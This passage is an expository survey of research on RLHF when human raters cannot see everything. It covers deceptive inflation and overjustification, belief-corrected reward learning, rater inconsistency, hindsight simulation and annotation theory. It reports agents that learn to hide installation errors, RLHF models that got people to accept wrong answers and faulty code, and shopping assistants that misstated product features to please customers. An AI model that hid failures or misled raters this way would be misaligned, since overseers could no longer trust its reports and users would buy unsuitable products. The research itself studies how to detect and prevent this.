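They then define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the teacher overestimates it more, on average, than the reference policy and it also looks better to the teacher. It shows *overjustification* if the teacher underestimates it less than the reference policy but it is in fact worse. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed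 but the student gets less help.

The main theorem compares a policy that RLHF rates best with one that really is best. It assumes that events fully determine what the teacher sees and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. If the first policy is not truly best, and RLHF does not also rate the second one best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. Averaged over everything that a policy might lead to,

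apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the other policy. Apparent return minus true return equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its overestimate must therefore be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both. A larger overestimate in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

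The theorem sorts failures into kinds, and doesn't say that RLHF has to fail. If the installation is likely to succeed and the teacher is suspicious enough, RLHF finds the best policy. But suspicion is no general cure, as another case in the same paper shows. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden one −6. Suppose the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. These are the returns of its three options, and how they look to a teacher who sees no mention of CUDA in the log and suspects a hidden failure:

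| Policy | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

With 50% suspicion, RLHF picks the worst policy, which is deceptive inflation. With 90% suspicion, it picks the open attempt, even though this will probably fail, because the log then proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification. No level of suspicion makes RLHF choose to stop, because a secret attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks at least as good.

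Neither definition mentions intent, so an agent that has learned by trial and error which logs people like can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing anybody's beliefs. An agent can also meet the definition of overjustification without justifying anything. In one of the paper's examples, the agent skips a task and the teacher, seeing nothing in the log, is 90% sure that the agent quietly succeeded. This counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because the best policy sometimes succeeds quietly and gets slightly too little credit, whereas an agent that does no work can't get less credit than it deserves.

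The model also holds the teacher's beliefs fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. If the teacher knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works, and reasoned perfectly, their mistakes would cancel out on average and RLHF would rank policies correctly. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Real teachers probably fall between these two extremes, since anyone who discovers one suppressed error will trust the next empty log less. For their mistakes to cancel out, they would have to update their beliefs as fast as training changes the agent.

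### Correcting for what the teacher believed

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the teacher. A system that knew the teacher's beliefs could interpret each judgement as being about what the teacher thought had happened. It could then learn V for every log from comparisons, up to a constant, but would still have to infer G from V.

Sometimes comparisons can't determine what the teacher values. In the first example, with p = 0.5, a teacher who values a hidden failure at −3 and a skipped task at 0 values the empty log at −1.5. So does a teacher who values a hidden failure at 1 and a skipped task at −4. The two teachers would make the same choices in every comparison, so collecting more comparisons would not help the system tell them apart. If the system inferred the second set of values, it would treat a hidden failure as the best of the three outcomes, whereas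 standard RLHF would be indifferent between a hidden failure and a skipped task. Correcting for the teacher's beliefs can therefore do more harm than ignoring them, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which it does.

They call what remains unknown the *ambiguity*, and describe it exactly. A return function G̃ fits all the comparisons if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

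Here c is a constant. The matrix **B** encodes the teacher's beliefs and maps returns to the values V. Its kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under those beliefs, such as adding 4 to the return of a hidden failure and subtracting 4 from that of a skipped task. **Γ** sums the rewards of individual situations into returns, and its image, im **Γ**, contains all the returns that some reward function could produce. So the ambiguity consists of the changes that average out to zero under the teacher's beliefs and that some reward function could produce. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

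When the second condition holds, comparisons can still reveal the value of outcomes the teacher doesn't see. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a package of numerical tools. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. But the teacher can recognize an attempt at NumPy that fails at the very start, and comparing this with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the value. The system can add that loss back to the value of installing Python and then failing at NumPy, which gives the value of installing Python and stopping. If the teacher is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and values such a log 4.5 above stopping, the system can work out that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping, even if the teacher has never seen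 one.

A second view of the same events can also help. Suppose the teacher in the first example sometimes hears the computer's fan running during the task, and raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 when they do. If they value the empty log at −1.5 without the fan and −2.4 with it, the only values that fit both numbers are −3 for a hidden failure and 0 for a skipped task.

Noise can therefore be less harmful than a consistent blind spot. Suppose a warning light shows the right colour 90% of the time, and the teacher knows this and thinks good and bad outcomes equally likely beforehand. The teacher's values for green and red differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true difference between the outcomes, so the system can divide by 0.8 to recover the true difference. If the light were always green, the system could not recover it. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for teachers who reason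 by Bayes' rule, even when the system doesn't know what colour the teacher saw. The result fails if the signals from one outcome are an exact blend of the signals from others.

All of this requires the system to know the teacher's beliefs, which it can't learn from comparisons alone. Even if it knows that a skipped task is worth 0, a value of −1.5 for the empty log could come from a teacher who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely and values it at −3, or from one who thinks it is 75% likely and values it at −2. As with the theorem on planners, evidence about choices has to be combined with an assumption about the person making them.

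### How well does the correction work?

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated teacher whose beliefs the system knew exactly. They used the CUDA and NumPy examples in four settings, with an extra cost of 1 for hiding an error or for cluttering the log with a long report of success. In each setting they gave the system the teacher's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, fitted a reward function with and without the correction, and computed the best policy for it. The last column gives the regret of standard RLHF, worked out from the rewards in the examples:

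| Task and chance of success | Teacher's belief on seeing nothing in the log | Standard RLHF | With the teacher's beliefs | Regret of standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops (best) | 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips the task | Installs quietly (best) | 2 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a long report | Installs quietly (best) | 0.5 |

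The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. But the theory predicts success only in the two NumPy cases, where there is no ambiguity. Both CUDA cases have some ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the one success there to luck. The result is only a proof of concept, since nobody knows a real teacher's beliefs exactly.

Fortunately, the system may not need to. When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return:

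error in the return ≤ (error in the beliefs) × (size of the return) × Q

Q depends on how clearly the teacher's beliefs separate the outcomes, and it can be large. Suppose two outcomes differ by 5. With a light that is right 90% of the time, the teacher's values for green and red differ by 4. A system that assumes the light is right 89% of the time divides by 0.78 instead of 0.8 and infers a difference of 5.1. If the light is right only 51% of the time, the teacher's values differ by 0.1. A system that assumes 52% then divides by 0.04 instead of 0.02 and infers 2.5, half the true difference. An error of one percentage point therefore matters much more when the teacher is nearly guessing than when they can nearly see what happened.

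### Beliefs about features

The bigger difficulty is writing down the person's beliefs. Someone who reads a log thinks something like "it probably worked, but it looks messy," rather than assigning a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced the log.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, which are general properties such as "the installation worked" or "the code is simple". Each course of events has a true amount of each feature, the teacher believes that it has some amount, which may be different, and the teacher gives each feature a weight. Then

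return = Σ (true amount of the feature) × (weight)

judgement = Σ (amount the teacher believes) × (weight)

A simulated robot hand from 2017 was meant to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the ball was in the hand. A system that accounted for this belief could treat their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for holding the hand in front of it.

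One of their examples shows how little evidence this can take. A child called Alice cares about four features of stories. To keep the algebra simple, she gives each story a score instead of choosing between pairs:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
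| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 2 twice from story 4 leaves one unit of non-linear plot, which must be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Story 2 then shows that moral lessons are worth −1, story 3 that scariness is worth 1, and story 1 that rule-breaking is worth −2. The four stories' scores are enough to predict her opinion of any other story, if she cares only about these four features.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when any weights that fit the teacher's judgements give the right return for every possible course of events. This holds whenever the true features of each course of events can be formed by adding and subtracting the features that the teacher believed they saw. Background knowledge can make up for missing evidence. Without story 3, Alice's scores would give no information about scariness, but a system given the fact that children like scary stories exactly as much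 as they dislike moral lessons could still work out the 1.

A more worrying example is a reviewer who judges pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security hole. If the reviewer never believes that any of the code has a hole, their judgements don't show how much they mind holes, so a return function that *rewards* security holes fits the evidence perfectly.

To solve this, the reviewer only has to judge one other piece of code in which they do spot a hole. That judgment determines the weight, which the system can then apply to the hole they missed, as long as it knows that they missed it. The reviewer's mistake can stay in the data. The same is true of the man with the petrol. If he never thinks that a glass in front of him contains petrol, his choices among drinks can't show what he thinks of petrol. But if he once smells it and pushes the glass away, a system that knows when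 he noticed the smell and when he didn't can learn that he wants gin and not petrol.

This is probably the most encouraging idea in either paper, because it requires teachers to avoid being fooled only some of the time, not always. The system still needs to know when they have been fooled.

### Using a belief model that is only good enough

Nobody has a list of the features that a real person cares about, or a record of how much of each feature they see in a given log. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. They say that one belief model *covers* another if, for any weights in the second model, some weights in the first model give the same return to every course of events and the same judgement of everything the teacher sees.

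Suppose a teacher cares about politeness in emails, while the system counts "please" and "thank you" separately. If politeness is the sum of the two counts, putting a weight on politeness is the same as putting that weight on each count. The system's model can therefore represent the teacher's preferences without a separate feature for politeness. More generally, this works whenever the same linear formula converts the system's features into the teacher's, both for their true values and for the values the teacher believes they have.

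If a covering model is also complete, the system can use it in place of the true model and still infer the right return. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so if a designer adds features to be safe, the system may be unable to identify the teacher's wishes even though its model can represent them. For example, if every email the teacher judged had both "please" and "thank you" or neither, the judgements would settle the weight on politeness but not the separate weights on the two phrases, and the system couldn't score an email with only one of them.

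Extra features can make the teacher's feedback ambiguous, but limiting their weights can remove the ambiguity. Lang and Forré give the example of a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The teacher sees the grid only from below, so they can tell which column the hand is in but not which row. If the model has a separate weight for every arrangement of hand and button, the weights might reward a press with the hand above the button and penalise one with the hand below it, and the two would cancel in the teacher's beliefs. If the designer assumes that the teacher doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, mirror-image arrangements must have equal weights. This removes the ambiguity, and the covering model then works as well as the true one.

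In practice, they suggest building covering models from *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad data, and using the model's internal activity in place of the list of features. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people recognise, because the translation is roughly linear, as covering requires. They call the proposal preliminary and leave the testing to others.

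This might not work. A capable model may well detect the security hole, but it also has to predict that this particular reviewer would miss it, which is a different skill. A model with thousands of internal features also needs thousands of sufficiently different judgements before it can be complete. RLHF already collects comparisons on that scale, so the number alone may not be an obstacle. Features that the teacher never notices are harder to handle, because more data of the same kind provides no information about them.

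### When the system misreads the situation

So far, the system has known what really happened and the teacher has not. The teacher can also know something the system does not. For example, a mother who compares two maths lessons may care mainly about whether her son understood. She can tell quite well by looking at him, while the system has to guess from his answers.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a problem of this kind. The true situation is hidden, and the system estimates it from a series of noisy signals, using a slightly wrong learned model of how situations change and what signals they produce. The teacher's choices follow the correct probabilities given the same signals, so the teacher's only errors are the random slips of the Boltzmann rule.

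Suppose that the boy has an 80% chance of having understood lesson A and a 40% chance for lesson B. If understanding is worth 5 to his mother, she values A at 2 more than B, and with β = 1 she picks it 88% of the time. Suppose also that the system estimates the chances at 70% and 50%. To explain the same choices with a gap of only 20 percentage points, it infers that understanding is worth 10. If it then weighs understanding against, say, an evening off, it gives understanding twice the importance that she does. More comparisons of the same two lessons would make the system more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

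Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, which has three parts:

- a statistical part, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons
- a part from the system's mistaken estimates of the situation
- a part from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons are too alike

Four times as many comparisons halve the first part but do not directly reduce the other two. With the recommended adjustment, those two grow roughly with the square root of the error in the system's estimates, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Past some point, money is better spent on understanding the situation than on asking more questions, and that point comes later when the system's errors are smaller. These are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that a real system would stop improving there.

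The analysis also shows when the system's mistakes build up over time. Each new estimate starts from the last one, and the model's error enters again at every step. The total stays under control if a number α is below 1, where

α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ)

κ_P measures how quickly the effect of past situations fades. It is 1 if the next situation doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if two different situations can lead to entirely different futures. κ_Φ is the same kind of measure for the signals, and is 1 if every situation produces the same signals. If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α = 0.5, and the bound on the estimation error never exceeds twice the error from a single step. With α = 0.9, the bound could reach ten times that error.

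In many tasks, the effects of earlier events persist. A program that failed to install is still missing an hour later, which makes κ_P zero or close to it. When κ_P is 0, α is at least 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic environments, which would include most of the software tasks in this section.

The limit also loosens very fast as the recordings being compared get longer. If the reward at each step can be anything from −1 to 1, the formula for five-step recordings contains a factor of about 22,000. Canceling that factor in the statistical part alone would take hundreds of millions of comparisons. The experiments used synthetic data, and real learning may go far better than the limit suggests. The result is more useful for identifying which errors extra comparisons can reduce than for deciding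 how many to collect.

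## Does informing people before asking them bring their answers closer to what they want?

The man with the petrol would give a better answer if somebody told him what was in the bottle and asked him again. That would be much simpler than modelling his beliefs and correcting for them afterwards. Similarly, anyone who trains a system on people's ratings could give the raters the relevant facts before they judge. How much this helps depends on why their uninformed answers go wrong and on who supplies the facts.

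### Ratings that change when the facts don't

Ratings can go wrong because raters are inconsistent as well as because they lack facts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts on harm. One person in their study rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

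The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, the researchers thought the exchange gave the rater no basis for an opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. In the same dataset, people's scores for very similar exchanges differed by 15 points or more about 20% of the time.

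More facts wouldn't help with the greeting, because there is nothing more to know about it. But some inconsistencies may come from ignorance. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. But the second request mentioned maximising power output, and someone who doesn't know that boron limits the reaction might take it for ordinary engineering. A sentence explaining what boron does could have brought the two scores together.

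Consistent raters are not necessarily well informed either. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Careful people may notice more harm, but part of the difference may arise because someone who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

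### What raters think the system can do

A rater's answer can also depend on beliefs that nobody asked about. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer a recording of it taking the cliff road. If the car learns from this preference but never learns to drive that well, it may drive off the cliff.

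The paper models the rater's choice with the usual Boltzmann formula, but replaces the reward for each step with its *advantage*:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected return from s in general. Both depend on how the rater imagines the car will drive afterwards. Two raters with the same reward function can therefore prefer different recordings if they imagine the car driving differently.

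Suppose getting through on the cliff road is worth 10, going over the edge is worth −10, and taking the inland road is worth 0. A rater who thinks the car would get through 80% of the time values the cliff road at 6. If the car can get through at most 30% of the time after training, the cliff road is worth −4. The paper proves that an error of δ in how a rater values one action lowers the trained policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here δ is 10, the difference between 6 and −4, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is 100, although the car loses only 4 by taking the cliff road instead of the inland road. The limit is loose partly because it also covers a car that faces the same choice repeatedly. The proof also assumes that raters always choose the option they value more and that training follows every preference exactly.

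Raters would ideally know how well the car will drive after training, but that is hard for anyone to predict. The paper describes a test of how much this knowledge matters, using simulated raters and four agents on a grid with two cliff squares. Each agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the raters assumed a share that could be wrong. The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed it never moved at random. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never did produced a better return than raters who knew the correct share (3.1 against 1.5).

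The paper then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group watched a simulated car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recordings of legal driving, each with one faster drive and one more cautious drive. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was fairly small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video.

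The paper recommends telling raters about a system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. This is good advice if the information is representative. But the experiment showed only that a video can change people's answers, and the video would have changed them whether or not the car drove that way.

### Answers that only look right

A rater's ignorance causes more harm once a system trains on their approval, because the system can learn what they fail to notice. This is how RLHF can produce what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program.

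After RLHF, people approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although the models were rarely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for one version of the question-answering model, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote for them.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the set-up. In the question-answering task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. The model that wrote the answers received only the beginning of the passage, and in more than 85% of cases this left out information it needed. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though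 it could still learn to be persuasive.

They reran one version of the task with a newer model and gave both the answering model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages mattered. Because they gave the passage to both models at once, the result doesn't show how much it would have helped to inform only the reward model. They also didn't repeat the study with people.

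Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, although those systems were trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

### Showing raters what happened next

When people ask for advice, some of the facts they need are about the future. A customer who has just asked a shopping assistant which television to buy knows whether the conversation was pleasant, but not whether the television will suit them. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement.

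Let s be one way things might be, such as the television having 8K resolution, and let U(s) be the return the customer can expect in that case. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the simulator gives to it. The assistant can change b by what it says. It can't change P, provided that the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

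Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant falsely promises 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the foresight value is 0.9. If the simulation accounts for the television's lack of 8K, the hindsight value is −1. The lie still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer makes the purchase look good to the rater.

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it gets the resolution wrong at random 10% of the time, a suitable television scores 0.8 on average and an unsuitable one −0.8, so honest recommendations still score higher. A consistent error would be worse, because if the simulator always showed one brand's televisions as 8K, the assistant would learn to recommend that brand.

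The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a rater has N steps of hindsight, the later steps can change a comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A few weeks might be enough to judge the choice of a television, but someone choosing a career may not know for years whether they chose well.

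### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of features for three products, and the customer had to ask about them. They scored each visit by a measure of *true utility*:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacked a feature the customer required
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

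If a customer needs 8K and two televisions have it, one at $1,475 and one at $1,807, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.82. Buying a $953 television without 8K scores −1, no matter how pleased the customer is with the price.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave all the ratings used for training. In the main experiments, it also simulated the outcomes. The assistants were smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are old and weak by 2026 standards. For each task, Llama-3.1-70B compared the service in two shops 11,000 times, either right after the conversations or after seeing how the customer's purchase turned out.

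With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose as training continued while true utility fell. These are the final results for one of the assistants, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

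An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed, since no other result scores below 0. Those customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight raised the average above 0, but it was still far from 1. The pattern was similar when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

In one of the failures, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the assistant said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. In this version of the test, the simulated outcome covered only the product the customer had bought, so raters would learn that it had adjustable racks but not that a suitable model was available for $180 less.

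### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished assistants. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

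| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the assistants almost the same, so they could not tell at the time which was serving them better. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that information can bring people's ratings closer to what they want, at least when they want something specific and don't yet know whether they got it.

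However, the experimenters chose what each shopper wanted, so the study could not test whether information helps people work out their own preferences. The participants also only tested the assistants and did not help train them. To check that the language model was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues compared its choices between shops with the majority choice of 30 people in each of 10 scenarios. The choices matched in all 10, which is encouraging, but a perfect result would still happen about one time in ten if the true rate of agreement were only 80%.

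### Teaching people how to answer

A rater can know all the facts and still answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. The rater compares two paths of three moves each. The first goes in the wrong direction and collects a coin, while the second goes towards the destination. The first path has earned −2 so far and the second −3, so a rater who adds up the points will prefer the first. But the first path leaves the van nine moves from the destination, so its final total can be at most 39, compared with 44 for the second, and a rater who thinks about the whole journey will prefer the second.

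In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get raters to answer in whichever of these ways the algorithm expected. After teaching everyone the scoring rules, they either showed people the relevant number for each path, trained them to work it out themselves, or changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people add up the points so far, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make them consider how far each path fell short of the best one.

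Showing people the numbers and training them each worked for both ways of answering. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically clear only for immediate outcomes, and each group had just nine people. In a version of the task that involved chance, another question moved people towards a way of answering that the researchers had not intended.

When people's answers matched the algorithm's assumptions, it usually learned a better reward function, but not always. People trained to add up the points did so more reliably than untrained people, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from the trained people's answers. People who learned the harder method on one game and then tried to apply it to another followed it no more closely than untrained people did, and they reported more trouble concentrating.

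Some of this does inform the raters. Someone who sees that a path falls five points short of the best one has learned something about its consequences. But calculating that number requires the reward function, which is what the system is trying to learn. Training and rewording are more practical, but they mainly make answers easier to interpret. Even if the man with the petrol learned to judge each drink by its immediate outcome, he would choose the wrong bottle because he would still think it held gin.

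Making answers easier to interpret is useful, but people may stop mentioning things they care about if the question leaves them out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't show whether people's own preferences would stay the same, because the researchers gave every participant a points system to work from.

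### Who chooses the information?

The main objection to informing raters is that whoever chooses the information can steer their answers without saying anything false. Suppose a flat has five good points and five bad ones, and a tenant gives each the same weight. An agent can make the flat seem worth 5 by mentioning only the good points, or −5 by mentioning only the bad ones. A system trained on the tenant's ratings could learn to do the same if it wrote the information the tenant reads before rating.

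One reply is that the information should come from a source independent of the system people are judging. In the shop, the simulator had no access to the conversation, so the assistant gained nothing by exaggerating. This worked even when the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, though true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them. So the source can apparently be the same kind of model as the assistant, as long as what the assistant says can't affect the outcome the rater sees.

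But this was an easy test of independence, because the simulator only had to work out whether a purchase met the customer's requirement and got no reward for making the customer happy. If a developer also trained the simulator on the ratings that followed its reports, reports of satisfied customers would get more reward, and the incentive to exaggerate would return. Developers could avoid this by keeping the simulator fixed while they train the assistant, or by using an outside source whose reward doesn't depend on the ratings.

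Even if the source is independent, someone still has to choose which facts it includes. In the dishwasher example, a simulator with nothing to gain could give only true information and still leave the customer unaware of the cheaper machine. The shop can easily fix this by telling raters everything about all three products, but there is no complete list of facts about moving to another country. Someone has to decide whether to mention the rents, the winters or how often emigrants come back, and an independent source can choose badly. Two sources may also leave out the same things, especially if they are language models trained on similar text.

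The teacher could choose what to ask, as the shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' study. That gives whoever provides the information less influence, but people don't ask about things they don't suspect. The man who thinks his petrol is gin probably wouldn't ask whether it was petrol. Another option is to brief people in several reasonable ways and trust only the answers that stay the same. With many raters, each can get a different briefing. A single teacher can't forget the first briefing before hearing the second, so the system would have to predict some of the answers instead of collecting them.

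### What a rating counts as

How much influence over raters is acceptable depends on why their judgements matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, labelled extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they favoured raters who agreed with them. If this is the aim, the designers may brief raters however they like and overrule them when they disagree. Steering the raters is then not a problem, but the system learns what the designers want rather than what the raters want.

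Under *evidence*, a rating helps to establish something that doesn't depend on what the rater says, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe or what a community finds offensive. Informing raters helps if it makes them more reliable. But if ten people judge a dose after reading the same mistaken leaflet, the designers learn little more from their agreement than from one person's answer. They would learn more from raters who checked the dose in different sources.

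Under *authority*, a judgement counts because of who made it. Coyne has in mind a representative group that acts like a small parliament, and he finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority just by being a rater. It is much more plausible that a person has authority over what to want for their own life. If so, a designer can't treat the teacher's aims as errors to correct just because the designer disagrees with them.

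Coyne argues that evidence and authority can often go together, but extension and authority can't. Choosing and coaching raters so that they agree with the designers takes away the independence their authority depends on. A system that aims at informed preferences has to treat part of a person's answer as evidence and part as authoritative. The man's statement that the bottle holds gin is evidence, which a chemist could correct, but he has authority over whether he would rather have gin than whisky.

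Coyne recommends that designers ask about each quality separately and treat each rating according to the kind of question it answers. In the shop, the product table shows whether a television has 8K, and the customer can decide whether 8K is worth another $500. "How satisfied are you?" combines the two questions, so the assistant can get a better rating by misstating the facts. Asking them separately removes much of that opportunity.

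The division is less clear for someone who is thinking of emigrating. Other people can tell her about rents and visas, but she has to predict how much she would miss her sister, and she may get that wrong. She also has to decide how much weight to give to missing her, which is up to her and might change once she has moved.

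## What do demonstrations and feedback show together that neither shows alone?

Someone can teach a self-driving car by driving it themselves or by choosing between recordings of it driving, and the two may conflict. In 2017 Basu and colleagues found that people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did. A system trained only on their driving would have copied a style they didn't want the car to have. Adding their choices could at least reveal the conflict, although the system would still need some idea of why they drove one way and chose another.

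### Every signal as a choice

To combine different kinds of evidence, a system needs to put them in a common form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating almost anything a teacher does as a choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify what the options were, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of the choice:

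P(c | R) = exp(β × R(what c stands for)) / the sum of the same expression over all the options

| What the teacher does | The options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two recordings | The two recordings | The recording she picks |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
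| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Staying where it is, or carrying on |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Everything she might have said | Any path that avoids the rug |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

The off switch shows why the teacher's options matter. We can't assign a reward to a button press by itself, but we know the teacher could have left the robot alone. Pressing the button therefore means that she preferred a stationary robot to whatever the robot was about to do.

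The table also helps explain why a demonstration and a comparison reveal different things. If both recordings show a robot reaching its destination, one across the rug and one around it, the system learns about the rug from the teacher's choice but learns nothing about the destination. If she walks to the destination herself, she has chosen her path over every path that ends somewhere else, so the system learns that she wants to get there. But it has to guess which paths she considered, and a wrong guess can mislead it, as happened with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

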